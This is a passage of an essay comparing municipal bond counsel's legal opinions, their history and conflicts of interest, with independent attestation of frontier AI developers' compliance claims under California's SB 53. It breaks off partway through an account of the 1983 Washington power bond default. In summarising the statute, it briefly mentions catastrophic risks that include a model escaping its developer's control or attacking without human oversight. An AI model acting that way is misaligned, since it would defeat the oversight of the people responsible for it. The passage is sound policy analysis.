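# Bond counsel's legal opinion as a model for independent attestation of AI developers' compliance claims

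## What a bond opinion says, who pays for it, and what AI developers would have attested

A bond opinion is a lawyer's written opinion that the bonds of a US state, city or other public agency are valid debts and, usually, that the interest on them is free of federal income tax. The lawyer or firm that gives it is called bond counsel. Investors who have never met bond counsel and have no lawyer of their own in the deal rely on the opinion when they buy. The National Association of Bond Lawyers (NABL), in *The Function and Professional Responsibilities of Bond Counsel* (2011), dates the practice to the late nineteenth century, when towns defaulted on bonds they had issued to help railroads, and buyers began to ask for a lawyer's opinion before buying. The buyers' side typically hired the lawyer then, but the borrower now usually hires and pays bond counsel.

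Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to make formal compliance claims, which say that they have obeyed a law or kept to their own published safety rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois. The public mostly has only the developer's word that a compliance claim is true, and outsiders would like someone to vouch for it. An attestation would be an outsider's signed statement that a stated claim meets a stated standard. Anyone who designs one has to decide who hires the attester, who pays, what exactly the attester signs, who can refuse to go ahead without the signature, and what happens when the attester is wrong. People in the bond market have been answering those questions for more than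 a century. Bond law and AI law grew up separately, so the comparison is an analogy that can suggest where an AI arrangement might fail but cannot prove that one will work.

### A school district sells bonds

In an invented example, the Maple Fork School District wants to borrow $40 million for a new high school, and its voters have approved. The district is the issuer, the public body that borrows by selling bonds. An underwriter, a securities firm, agrees to buy the whole issue and resell it to investors in smaller amounts. A dentist buys $25,000 of the bonds that come due in twenty years. The district also hires a law firm as bond counsel, which spends some weeks drafting resolutions, reading the election records and collecting certificates from district officials. On the day of the closing, the underwriter pays, the district delivers the bonds and bond counsel hands over the signed opinion.

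NABL's *Role of Underwriters Counsel* (2023) explains that if investors walk away before closing, the underwriter must generally buy the bonds anyway, unless an exception in its purchase contract applies. Suppose the Maple Fork contract makes a missing bond opinion one of those exceptions. The underwriter could then refuse to close, and would have good reason to, because it could hardly resell the bonds. *The Selection and Evaluation of Bond Counsel* (Weeks, Caprera and colleagues, 1998) states that bonds are normally not marketable without an opinion from nationally recognized bond counsel. A buyer who stands to lose money can therefore stop the deal without a regulator having to act.

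A buyer cares so much about this legal formality because the law on void public debt is harsh. If a public body borrows beyond its legal powers, the lender cannot recover the money even on grounds of fairness, and the municipality keeps it, according to NABL's *State Law Issues* (2023). A modern example of the danger is Orange County, California, which threatened to repudiate some of its debt as invalid during its 1994 bankruptcy. The dentist has no practical way to find out whether the Maple Fork board had a quorum when it voted.

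### What bond counsel vouches for

The opinion usually covers validity, the source of payment, and tax.

On validity, counsel states that the district duly authorized and executed the bonds and that they are its binding obligations. In plainer terms, a bondholder could go to court and enforce the promise to pay, as NABL's *Bond Counsel Opinion* glosses it. Getting there is mostly patient checking of state law. NABL lists the questions. Did the state properly create the district, and did its board members properly win their seats? Did the board give notice of its meeting, hold the required number of readings and put a proper measure on the ballot? Does the new debt fit under the state's debt limit, which is often a percentage of the taxable property in the district? Does a school count as a public purpose? (It does. A store for a private retailer is a harder case, and one that has gone to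 court.)

Counsel identifies the source of payment for the bonds. Maple Fork might pledge its full faith and credit, including its power to raise property taxes, which makes these general obligation bonds. A water authority might instead pledge only the revenue from its customers' bills. The difference matters a great deal to bondholders if the issuer runs short of money.

Counsel states whether and how far the interest is exempt from federal income tax, and from state income tax where there is one. For an investor who pays tax at 35 percent, a tax-free bond at 4 percent yields as much after tax as a taxable one at about 6.2 percent. The tax conclusion also depends on the bond's validity, since courts have read the federal exemption as covering only obligations that arise from a proper use of the state's borrowing power. If the Maple Fork election was defective, the dentist could therefore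 lose the exemption as well as the principal.

An opinion with only customary assumptions and limits is an unqualified opinion, and bond counsel may give one only if "firmly convinced" that the highest court of the relevant jurisdiction, acting reasonably and properly briefed, would reach the same conclusions. That court is the state's highest court for questions of state law and the US Supreme Court for federal tax. Because courts have decided few cases on tax-exempt bonds, NABL's *Preparing to Deliver the Bond Opinion* (2022) also lets counsel sign the federal tax opinion if firmly convinced that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would concur or acquiesce. The "firmly convinced" wording dates from 2003. Before that, the accepted test was that it would be unreasonable for a court to hold the contrary. In *Unpacking the New Model Bond Opinion Report*, McCoog (2024), then NABL's president,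 announced that the fifth edition of NABL's *Model Bond Opinion Report* (2024) would reaffirm the high degree of confidence that counsel should have.

This standard came from the profession. NABL acknowledges that it has no power to make authoritative rules, and the standard holds because lawyers, underwriters and courts have come to expect it. A lawyer in another field who is fairly but not wholly sure can write an opinion that sets out the reasoning, or one with the phrase "while the matter is not free from doubt". Bond counsel can do so too, but then the opinion is no longer unqualified, and investors and the other parties to bond deals resist any exception that is not plainly customary. In practice, counsel must either give an unqualified opinion or put the deal in trouble. That makes the opinion easy to read for people without lawyers, but it puts a lot of pressure on a lawyer whose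 confidence falls just short of the standard.

Counsel's legal conclusions rest on facts that come largely from the issuer. Tax law, for example, restricts private business use of a building financed with tax-exempt bonds, so counsel will ask Maple Fork whether a private company is going to run the cafeteria or rent the gymnasium. A district official will sign a certificate with the answer. According to NABL, counsel has a duty to ask about the facts that matter but generally no duty to audit or independently verify the answers. Counsel's reliance on them must be reasonable, and counsel may not ignore red flags. NABL warns practitioners that answers are "worthless" if the official did not understand the question, and that IRS examiners typically give no weight to a certificate that merely repeats a legal conclusion, such as a statement that the bonds carry no federal guarantee. A useful certificate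 records what happened or what the issuer expects to happen.

Counsel vouches only for the law and the facts on the date of issue, and ordinarily takes on no duty to tell anyone about later changes. If Maple Fork leases half the school to a private firm in year six, the opinion was still right when counsel signed it. The opinion is a professional judgment, not a guarantee, so investors bear the risk that a court will disagree. It also doesn't cover whether the district can afford its debts, whether the price is fair, or whether the bonds suit a dentist near retirement. A valid bond can still default, and others, mainly the rating agencies, sell opinions about that risk.

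Within those limits, an unusually wide group of people may rely on the opinion, meaning that the law may protect them if they acted on it, even though they did not hire its author. The extent of that protection varies by state. In an ordinary business deal, only the addressees of a closing opinion may rely on it, and lawyers bargain hard over the list. NABL describes a bond opinion as normally meant for the issuer, the underwriters, any trustee and the bondholders, regardless of who engaged counsel or to whom the opinion is addressed. Bondholders include people who buy later from other investors, so if the dentist sells in year nine, the next owner relies on the same nine-year-old letter. Lawyers once printed the opinion on the bond certificate itself, which is partly why it is so short. Today its text almost always appears in the offering document.

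### The client, the fee and the temptation

This assurance is for investors, but they are usually not the client. According to *6.2.2 Attorneys*, a chapter of the California State Treasurer's guide for public borrowers, the issuer usually engages bond counsel and has the attorney-client relationship. The opinion is addressed to the issuer, but it is meant for bondholders to rely on. Any arrangement like this, in which the party under examination chooses and pays the examiner, can be called "auditee pays".

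Many bond lawyers used to avoid the awkwardness by describing themselves as counsel to the transaction, or to the future bondholders. NABL now advises against this, because a lawyer needs a client who can receive advice and give consent, and "all future bondholders" can do neither. So bond counsel must serve the issuer and be objective at the same time. NABL argues, reasonably, that the two are compatible. An issuer wants its bonds to sell, and an opinion that merely argued a plausible case for validity would not reassure anybody, so the issuer is best served by a lawyer who does not argue its case. The argument is much weaker a week before closing, when counsel has found a flaw and the district has already signed a contract with a builder. The issuer would then be best served, at least in the short run, by a lawyer who appears objective but signs the opinion despite the flaw.

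Model Rule 2.3 of the American Bar Association (ABA) lets a lawyer evaluate a client's affairs for someone else's use if the lawyer reasonably believes that doing so is compatible with the rest of the relationship with the client. If the evaluation is likely to harm the client's interests materially, the client must first give informed consent. Information that the lawyer does not need to disclose for the evaluation stays confidential. Under the ABA's comments on the rule, a lawyer who is defending a client against fraud charges should not normally evaluate the same matter for outsiders. Also under the comments, the report should describe any material limits on the investigation, and the lawyer may never knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law in it. The model rule binds lawyers only once their state adopts it. Washington did so in 1985, and the present version of Washington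 Courts' *RPC 2.3 Evaluation for Use by Third Persons* (1985) has the same three clauses.

The rule requires compatibility and candor, but not independence. It does not stop the client from choosing the evaluator, paying the evaluator or hiring the same firm for other work. Bond counsel often gives an opinion on a transaction that it helped to structure and whose documents it drafted. Some states have stricter rules on particular conflicts. California, for example, forbids the same lawyer to act as both bond counsel and underwriter's counsel in a local bond sale.

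Many bond counsel fees are contingent on closing, or effectively so, according to NABL. The firm collects its fee if Maple Fork's bonds close, but may earn nothing for weeks of work if it refuses to sign and the deal falls through. The ABA's rules allow contingent fees so long as the client signs a written agreement. NABL and the Government Finance Officers Association, which represents the officials who do the borrowing, both warn about these fees but leave the decision to the people with the conflict of interest. NABL suggests that in complex or novel deals counsel should consider whether a contingent fee leaves room for enough objectivity. The association's *Types of Legal Counsel* urges caution because such fees could create an incentive to issue bonds inappropriately.

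Some arithmetic shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose a firm has n clients, each of which pays the same fee, F. At Maple Fork the firm finds a problem with the ballot measure that leaves it less than firmly convinced. If it refuses to give a clean opinion, it loses F. If it shades the opinion, signing as though it had no doubt, it keeps F. But there is a chance p that someone later discovers that the clean opinion was false, and in that event a share s of the other n − 1 clients leave. The expected cost is p × s × (n − 1) × F. Shading pays when the fee exceeds that cost:

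F > p × s × (n − 1) × F, or p < 1/(s(n − 1)).

The fee cancels out, so the threshold depends on how many other clients the firm has and the share of them, s, that it would lose. With 200 clients and s equal to one half, the threshold is 1/99.5, so a firm that cared only about fees would still refuse to shade its opinion unless it put the chance of discovery below about 1 percent. With 20 clients the threshold rises to about 10.5 percent, which makes the deterrent much weaker.

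The value of s depends on how underwriters react to a bad opinion. A water authority across the state has no obvious reason of its own to drop its lawyers over a bad opinion for a school district, and it might even like lenient lawyers, but it needs a firm whose opinions underwriters accept. There is no official register of recognized bond counsel. NABL admits that the definition is circular: a firm is recognized if underwriters accept its opinions, and underwriters accept its opinions if it is recognized. Discipline therefore depends on buyers noticing and remembering bad opinions. If underwriters stopped accepting the firm's opinions altogether, every client would have to leave, s would be 1, and the threshold for a 200-client firm would fall to about 0.5 percent. If underwriters did little and only one client in twenty left, the threshold would be about 10 percent.

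The formula does not supply p. A defect might be discovered through an IRS examination, a taxpayer's lawsuit or an issuer in financial trouble looking for a way out of its debts. If nobody has a motive to look for a defect, it could go undiscovered until the bonds mature.

The model omits three reasons to refuse. The first is legal liability. Investors may sue, and federal securities law covers a lawyer who gives an opinion without a reasonable basis, so a false opinion can cost far more than lost fees. The second is professional discipline. A lawyer can lose the license to practice, and in 2010 the IRS suspended a bond lawyer from practice before it for at least two years over a false tax opinion on bonds for an office building outside the issuer's territory. The third is honesty, which would lead plenty of lawyers to refuse at any value of p.

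But the model also makes the firm look too trustworthy, because it treats the firm as a single decision-maker. The partner who handles Maple Fork may depend on three clients for income. With n = 3 and s = one half, the threshold is 100 percent, so on fees alone, shading pays for this partner unless discovery is certain. Internal review is an obvious remedy, since colleagues with other clients to protect have a reason to say no. Many bond firms have procedures for reviewing opinions, in some cases because their liability insurance contracts require it.

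### What AI developers claim

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the closest thing AI developers have to the bond lawyer's checklist. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

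The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

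Under SB 53, a large developer makes four kinds of claims, some of which would be much harder for an outsider to check than others.

The simplest claim is that the developer has published a safety framework, which describes how it identifies and manages severe risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. Anyone can check most of this online, except what the developer has redacted to protect trade secrets or security.

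A harder claim to attest is that the developer has followed its framework. SB 53 makes this a legal duty, and a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Checking compliance requires access to internal records and judgment about what the framework's often general language commits the company to. Because the developer writes the framework, it can comply fully with a weak one. Similarly, a bond opinion can correctly state that a bond is valid even if the bond is a terrible investment.

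Developers also make claims about risk. At or before the release of a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Whether the developer carried out an assessment is a question of fact, but the quality of the assessment is a scientific question on which experts may well disagree.

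The last kind of claim concerns incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An outsider can easily compare a report with the logs, but it is difficult to vouch that no reportable incident went unreported.

SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The statute does not require anyone outside the company to confirm those statements. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the release report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer could apparently satisfy the disclosure duty by saying it used none. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi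 and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while government bodies verify what they say. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which seems right given the text of the statute. Officials receive reports, employees who raise concerns have legal protection, and the Attorney General can sue, but nobody is assigned to inspect the developer's practices. Illinois has gone further and requires an annual audit.

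Evaluations, audits and attestations are different things, though people discussing AI often use the words interchangeably. Suppose a developer has committed in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to hold back any model that crosses a threshold. In an evaluation, specialists question the model and measure how much help it gives. In an audit of the company's conduct, reviewers read the test logs, check the dates and interview staff to establish whether the tests came before the release decision and whether the people who made that decision applied the threshold. An attestation is the signed statement that follows, for instance that the developer complied with that part of its framework between January and June. A good evaluation result doesn't show that the company complied, since it may have skipped half the steps it promised, and a company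 that followed every step may still release a model that later proves dangerous.

Bond counsel gives an attestation without an audit. Counsel reads the law and the documents but takes many of the remaining facts from the issuer's certificates. That is tolerable for Maple Fork because the facts that decide validity are mostly public acts (a vote, a notice, a ballot) and the hard part is the law, in which counsel is expert. A frontier developer's legal duties, by contrast, fit on a few pages, and almost everything in doubt is a fact inside the company.

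## Railroad-aid bonds: buyers begin to demand a lawyer's opinion

In the 1850s and 1860s, farming towns and counties across the American Midwest wanted railroads because cheap freight would raise the value of their land, and a line that went elsewhere might ruin them. They had little cash, so they borrowed. States had earlier borrowed for canals and railroads, but nine of them defaulted in the long slump after the Panic of 1837, and many states then restricted or banned such borrowing in their constitutions. *The Municipal Bond Cases Revisited* (Buccola and Buccola, 2020) describes how local governments took over the borrowing. Municipal debt grew from about $27 million in 1843 to $200 million in 1860, and passed $1 billion by 1900.

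A railroad-aid bond usually began with promoters, who obtained a charter from the state legislature and permission for local governments near the route to issue bonds. A county then gave its bonds to the railroad company, sometimes as a gift but more often in exchange for shares. The company sold the bonds through a New York investment bank and spent the cash on construction. The county then owed decades of payments to investors in the Northeast and Europe.

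Some of the railroads never reached the towns that had issued bonds for them, and others were a disappointment. In the years after the Panic of 1873, as much as a fifth of all municipal debt in the country was in default. Hundreds of towns and counties went further and repudiated their bonds, denying that they owed anything. They argued that the bonds were *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). A municipality has only the powers that state law gives it, so a bond that its officials issued in violation of a legal limit was not the municipality's act. If a court agreed, the bondholders usually got nothing.

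### What was wrong with the bonds

Dubuque, Iowa, issued bonds to buy shares in the Dubuque Western railroad and later stopped paying the interest. A group of New York investors sued. According to the US Supreme Court's *Gelpcke v. City of Dubuque* (1864), the deciding question was whether the city had the power to issue bonds for that purpose. Dubuque's charter let the council borrow for "any public purpose" after putting the question to the citizens. When the city issued the bonds, Iowa's highest court had always held that aid to a railroad was a proper public purpose. In 1862, after a new constitution required its judges to be elected, the Iowa court ruled the opposite.

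The US Supreme Court enforced the bonds anyway. Constituting America's *Gelpcke v. City of Dubuque (1863)* quotes the Court's reasoning that a contract valid under the law as the courts understood it when it was made stays valid even if a court later changes its mind. Justice Samuel Miller, an Iowan, dissented because he thought state judges should have the final say on their own constitution. The decision cost Dubuque $450,000 plus several years' interest, and according to the local history site Encyclopedia Dubuque, the city was still carrying the debt in the 1920s.

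The rule in *Gelpcke* protected only good-faith holders of bonds that the city had issued before the Iowa court reversed its position. Mount Pleasant, another Iowa city, gave a railroad $50,000 of bonds on condition that the company spend the proceeds in the city's county. The company finished eighteen miles of track in a different county and went broke. The city got its bonds back in 1865 and the council burned them. A creditor of the railroad claimed the bonds but lost in *Foote v. Mt. Pleasant* (US Circuit Court for the District of Iowa, 1878), partly because he had never become a good-faith holder.

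Dubuque's dispute was about purpose, but the most common factual complaint was about voting. Knox County, Indiana, gave a railroad $200,000 of bonds under a law that required approval by a majority of voters. Five years later it stopped paying, arguing that it had not given proper notice of the election. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1859. County officials had stated on the bonds that they were issuing them under the authorizing law, and the Court held that the county could not contradict its officials once an innocent buyer had relied on their statement, a rule lawyers call estoppel. A buyer in New York had no way of knowing what notices had been posted in rural Indiana, and would have struggled to prove it to a local jury.

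Bonds could also be void because they exceeded a debt limit. Dixon County, Nebraska, issued 87 bonds of $1,000 each to aid a railroad, although state law capped such debt at 10 percent of the county's taxable property. The county valued that property at a little over $587,000, so the bonds came to almost 15 percent. Nearly four-fifths of the voters had approved them, and officials seem to have misread a new clause in the state constitution as raising the cap to 15 percent. The bonds carried a statement that they complied with the law, but in 1884 the Supreme Court held them void. Each bond disclosed the size of the issue, and the law made the county's valuation the official one, so any buyer could have calculated that the debt exceeded the limit.

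### How often the buyers lost

NABL quotes the historian Charles Fairman, who counted about two hundred Supreme Court decisions on railroad-aid bonds between 1864 and 1888. For a time these cases took up more of the Court's business than any other category. Fairman and most later scholars believed the Court sided with the bondholders almost every time.

That belief is hard to reconcile with the usual account of where bond counsel came from. According to NABL's *History of Bond Law*, courts found many millions of dollars of bonds invalid, towns then struggled to sell new ones, and dealers hired reputable lawyers to win buyers back. But if the Supreme Court enforced nearly all the bonds, buyers would seem to have had little need for the lawyers.

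Buccola and Buccola read every Supreme Court case on the validity of municipal bonds from 1859 to 1899 and found that the Court was much less friendly to bondholders than its reputation suggests. Excluding near-duplicates, there were 172 cases, about 80 percent of them about railroads, and the issuer won 57, or 33 percent. Issuers won only one of the first fifteen cases. Bondholders' early wins included *Gelpcke*, the most famous of the early cases, and may be why historians remembered the Court as their ally. Between 1884 and 1893, issuers won 28 of 47 cases, or about 60 percent.

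These figures are shares of lawsuits, and clearly valid bonds seldom reached the Supreme Court, so the figures don't measure how likely an ordinary bond was to fail. They do make the usual account more plausible, since NABL places the first hiring of independent lawyers in the late 1870s and early 1880s, when issuers were starting to win more often. The link between the rulings and the hiring is still an inference from timing. Buyers also had reason to fear lawsuits they would win, because a bondholder who sued had already stopped receiving interest, and some communities refused to pay the taxes needed to satisfy a judgment. President Grant once threatened to send troops to collect those taxes.

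The pattern of wins and losses explains even better why buyers would want a lawyer. Estoppel protected them against false statements of fact, as in Knox County, and it settled 53 of the 172 cases wholly or largely. It did not protect them against mistakes of law, because anyone could look up the law. In 1875 the Court held void bonds that Topeka, Kansas, had issued to help an iron works, because it saw a manufacturer as a private business, whatever jobs it might bring. It had upheld bonds for a railroad the term before. Issuers won 49 of the 128 cases that raised a substantial legal objection. Buyers therefore carried the risk on just the questions that a specialist in municipal law could answer from a desk in New York. The specialist could also check that the bonds contained the necessary statements of fact, since a missing statement left the buyer unprotected.

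Bond counsel's habit of taking facts from the issuer was therefore safer in the nineteenth century than it looks. If a county lied about its election, a court could still make it pay, so believing the lie left the bondholder no worse off. A court can fine an AI developer for wrongly stating that it tested a model for dangerous abilities, but holding the developer to its word does not make the model safe. An attester who relied on the developer's facts without checking them would be copying bond counsel's method without the legal protection that helped make it reasonable.

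### From the town's lawyer to the buyer's

According to NABL, early bond buyers relied on the issuer's own statements, an opinion from the issuer's local counsel, or both, and these sometimes proved unreliable. NABL doesn't say how often, or whether the local lawyers were careless, biased or inexperienced. Any of these is possible. A country lawyer might see only one bond issue in a career, and would have been reluctant to tell neighbors that their railroad bonds were illegal.

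The first lawyers to vouch for municipal bonds worked for the issuer, and the arrangement failed. Letting the issuer choose the lawyer may have caused the failure, but the local lawyers probably also lacked expertise, and they had no reputation among distant buyers to lose. The history doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

Underwriters and purchasers then began to get opinions from lawyers they trusted, who were expert in municipal law and independent of the issuer. The lawyer read the transcript, the file documenting each step the issuer had taken. *Municipal Bonds* (Brown, 1922) reprints a New York law firm's list of what this file should contain for a New Jersey issue. The firm wanted certified minutes of the council meetings, newspaper clippings to prove that the town had published its notices, and proof that any member absent from a special meeting had received notice of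 it, not just that the notice had been mailed. Town clerks found some of the requests baffling, but one bond attorney quoted in the book insisted on getting whatever he asked for.

By 1900 such opinions were well established, even though issuers in some states could ask a court to confirm a bond's validity in advance. Buyers' lawyers were willing to reject bonds from large borrowers. The Maine Attorney General's *Bonds Signed by Former Governor and Treasurer* (1921) records a dispute over a state loan for military service. Lawyers for the Equitable Trust Company of New York had advised that the bonds were invalid because the wrong people had signed them. The Attorney General complained that Equitable had helped dictate the bonds' terms, form and date, but conceded that Maine had to deliver legal bonds signed by the right officials.

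### The issuer starts to hire

Brown, a New York lawyer, reported in 1922 that it "has become usual" for municipalities to hire expert counsel before starting a bond issue. The municipality would then advertise counsel's opinion as free to the winning bidder.

The reasons were mostly practical. If the buyer's lawyer began work only after the sale, the market could fall while everyone waited for papers. Dealers bid less for bonds that no recognized lawyer had yet approved, and an editor of the trade newspaper *Bond Buyer* argued that the higher price repaid the cost of the opinion. If the buyer's lawyer refused to approve the bonds, the dealer still had to pay its lawyers, and the city was likely to suspect that the dealer had regretted its bid and told them to find a problem. Brown insisted that reputable lawyers never did this, but admitted that they found it hard to prove. The courts generally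 let a dealer withdraw if its bid was conditional on its own lawyer's approval, unless the city could show bad faith or gross negligence.

The suspicion is worth taking seriously because a lawyer paid by the buyer also has a conflict of interest. If the buyer wants to escape a bad bargain, the lawyer has a reason to reject a good bond. Having the issuer pay made the process faster and calmer, but it gave the lawyer a reason to approve a bad bond, which is much worse for investors than rejecting a good one.

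Historical accounts do not settle who first hired the lawyers or when hiring shifted from buyers to issuers. According to NABL, dealers and purchasers hired the first independent lawyers. Washington Monthly's *Congress & Money*, a hostile but well-informed magazine history from the 1980s, agrees that bankers hired them before governments did. The SEC Historical Society's *The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board Gallery on Municipal Securities Regulation* reports that issuers hired them from the start, and calls it curious that people nonetheless thought of them as representing the buyers. Most likely, buyers usually hired first, the change came gradually between the 1880s and the early 1920s, and both arrangements coexisted for years. Brown still gives instructions for sales in which the purchaser hires the lawyer. Credit rating agencies later moved from investor to issuer payment too,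 with worse results.

The buyer's lawyer had checked documents that other people had written. Once cities hired the specialist at the outset, Brown explains, the specialist drafted the ordinance and resolutions as well as giving the opinion. This probably prevented many mistakes, since it is easier to write a valid ordinance than to repair an invalid one, but it also meant that specialists were giving opinions on documents they had drafted themselves.

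The city now chose and paid the lawyer, but unlike the town's own lawyer, this one had to be someone the buyers would accept.

### Who counts as recognized

A "recognized" lawyer was only one whose opinions underwriters accepted, so it matters how lawyers won that acceptance. In 1922 it depended partly on region. Brown noted that some lawyers' opinions sold bonds in certain parts of the country but not in others, and that some lawyers approved kinds of bonds that others would not. In an oral history for the SEC Historical Society (2014), Robert Dean Pope, who became a bond lawyer in 1974, recalled that firms in New York, and to a lesser extent Chicago, had dominated the work for decades.

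A lawyer new to the field can gain acceptance through a cover opinion. NABL explains that an issuer that hires an unrecognized lawyer may also need an opinion from a recognized one to sell its bonds, until the market accepts the newcomer's opinion alone. The established firm presumably checks the work carefully before lending its name. This is a sensible apprenticeship, but it gives established firms some control over who may compete with them. The first people to attest to AI developers' claims would have no established firm to sign beside them.

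The closest thing to a list of recognized bond counsel is a directory known as the Red Book, which does not certify the firms it lists. For the spring 2011 edition, a law firm qualified if in the previous two years it had given a sole legal opinion on one bond sale, or had served on one as underwriter's counsel, co-counsel or issuer's counsel. The publisher expressly made no other representation about the firms, and the list did not distinguish firms that handled simple school bonds from those that handled complex private projects. NABL's membership directory carries a similar disclaimer. Firms still advertise their Red Book listing. For example, Bond, Schoeneck & King, a New York firm, says it is included "as nationally recognized bond counsel".

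For most of the twentieth century, the lack of a real register may not have mattered much, because the people involved knew one another. Washington Monthly describes a small, comfortable fraternity of bond lawyers who typically charged 1 percent of a $1 million issue for work that might take a few hours. It repeats a legend that no bond lawyer would consider approving an issue that a colleague had rejected. If the legend is true, the custom was valuable, because an issuer rejected by one firm could not simply try another.

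The club broke up as the market grew. New long-term municipal bonds rose from less than $14 billion in 1971 to $85 billion in 1983, and corporate law firms entered the field for the fees. Carl Trauernicht, a St. Louis bond lawyer whose firm had once been the city's only bond firm, showed the magazine's reporter a Red Book page with fifteen or twenty local names. "They can't all be experts!" he complained. Some of the new firms wrote the state laws under which they later gave opinions. A partner at one of the most successful said that if the law made a street one-way, some attorneys would stop there, while his firm would ask whether you could walk the other way on the sidewalk.

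## The Washington power default of 1983 and public checks on validity

In 1983, holders of $2.25 billion of municipal bonds learned that the contracts backing their bonds were void. Two law firms had vouched for most of those contracts in writing at every bond sale. The default on these bonds was the largest in the municipal market up to that time.

The issuer was the Washington Public Power Supply System (the Supply System), a public agency whose members were 19 utility districts and four cities in Washington State. It built power plants but had no retail customers and could not levy taxes, so repayment of its bonds depended on revenue that others had promised it.

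The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, in effect made that promise for the Supply System's first three nuclear plants. Local utilities bought shares of each plant's output and assigned them to Bonneville, which paid by reducing the utilities' power bills. Bonneville therefore took the risk that a plant would never run. The Supply System finished only one of the three, and Bonneville kept paying for all of them.

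### Contracts to pay for nothing

Bonneville could not do the same for Projects 4 and 5 because new tax regulations would have made such bonds taxable and Bonneville was running out of bills to reduce. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission later investigated the arrangement that replaced Bonneville's, and its staff report, SEC (1988), is the fullest account of the lawyers' part in it.

Eighty-eight public utilities and cooperatives across the Northwest signed identical contracts, dated July 14, 1976. Each bought a share of "project capability", which the contract defined as the electricity, "if any", that the plants could generate. Each promised to pay its share of the costs, including the debt on the bonds, even if the plants never opened. Lawyers call this a take-or-pay or "dry hole" clause. If a utility defaulted, a "step-up" clause required the others to cover its share.

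The Supply System sold bonds fourteen times between February 1977 and March 1981. It borrowed $2.25 billion, which equaled the original estimate for building both plants, but at the last sale one plant was 16 percent complete and the other 11 percent. Two months later the estimate was almost $12 billion. The Supply System stopped construction and in January 1982 abandoned both plants. The utilities had to begin paying one year after that. With interest, they would owe about $7 billion.

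Many of the utilities refused to pay. In April 1983 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (1983) reported that some were paying into an escrow account that the Supply System probably could not use until a court had decided who owed what. The reserve fund could probably cover the July interest payment, but without new money the Supply System would default by January 1, 1984. Chemical Bank, the trustee for the bondholders, had already asked the Washington courts to declare that the utilities must pay.

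### No power to sign

In *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court ruled against the bondholders. The case concerned the 28 Washington cities and utility districts among the participants, which together owed about 68 percent of the money. The court found no legal authority for them to sign the contracts.

State law let these utilities buy electricity, but the court thought that an unconditional promise to pay, even if no electricity was delivered, could hardly count as buying it. State law also let them build or acquire power plants, but the Supply System and one private company owned these plants, so the court considered whether the utilities had enough control to count as owners. The court called the participants' committee a rubber stamp. The committee could review budgets and large contracts, but a proposal passed automatically unless 20 percent of the participants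 objected within 15 days.

The bondholders' best precedent was a 1960 decision that let Seattle pledge revenue to a regional sewage agency, on the reasoning that a city with the power to provide sewers must also have the power to pay for them. The court hearing the bondholders' case rejected the comparison because Seattle had paid for a service as it received it. The court also said that any doubt about a municipal power counts against the municipality, and that a guarantee does not become lawful just because investors insist on one.

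Washington's statute for joint nuclear projects required each participant to own part of the plant and made each responsible only for its own debts. The 1976 contracts gave participants no ownership and made them responsible for one another's debts. Unlike South Carolina, Massachusetts, Virginia and several other states, Washington had not passed a law expressly allowing utilities to sign take-or-pay contracts.

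Many lawyers thought the court was wrong. The trial judge had upheld the same contracts as a matter of law seven months earlier. Justice Utter, dissenting, argued that public utilities need flexibility to finance expensive plants, and that the deal may well have been the most economical one available when they signed it. When the case returned to the Washington Supreme Court in 1984 as *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*, a justice writing separately counted four scholarly articles on the first ruling, all critical. Degginger (1984), in an article also titled *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*, argued that the court had misapplied its own distinction between acts wholly outside a public body's powers and acts within those powers but performed irregularly.

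Despite the criticism, the court also released the remaining utilities in 1984, reasoning that the first ruling had frustrated the purpose of their contracts and that everyone had signed under a shared mistake.

As Buccola and Buccola point out, the litigation was about the utilities' obligation to buy power that did not exist. Investors were left with revenue bonds that had no revenue to repay them, without any court having to hold the bonds themselves void. An opinion that covered only the issuer's power to borrow would have missed this danger.

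### What counsel wrote and what they left out

Wood Dawson, a small New York firm, was the Supply System's bond counsel, and Houghton Cluck of Seattle was its special counsel. Both worked for the issuer, and Houghton Cluck had helped set it up and had done legal work for it ever since. At each closing the two firms delivered identical opinion letters, in which each said it had "examined into the validity of" 72 of the contracts and considered them valid and enforceable.

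Rating agencies and underwriters relied heavily on these letters. Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave the bonds high ratings partly because the utilities had promised to pay, and they assumed the promise was valid because bond counsel was prepared to sign. The underwriters did no investigation of their own. In the one sale they negotiated, in 1980, the only letter on whether the disclosure was adequate came from the issuer's bond counsel.

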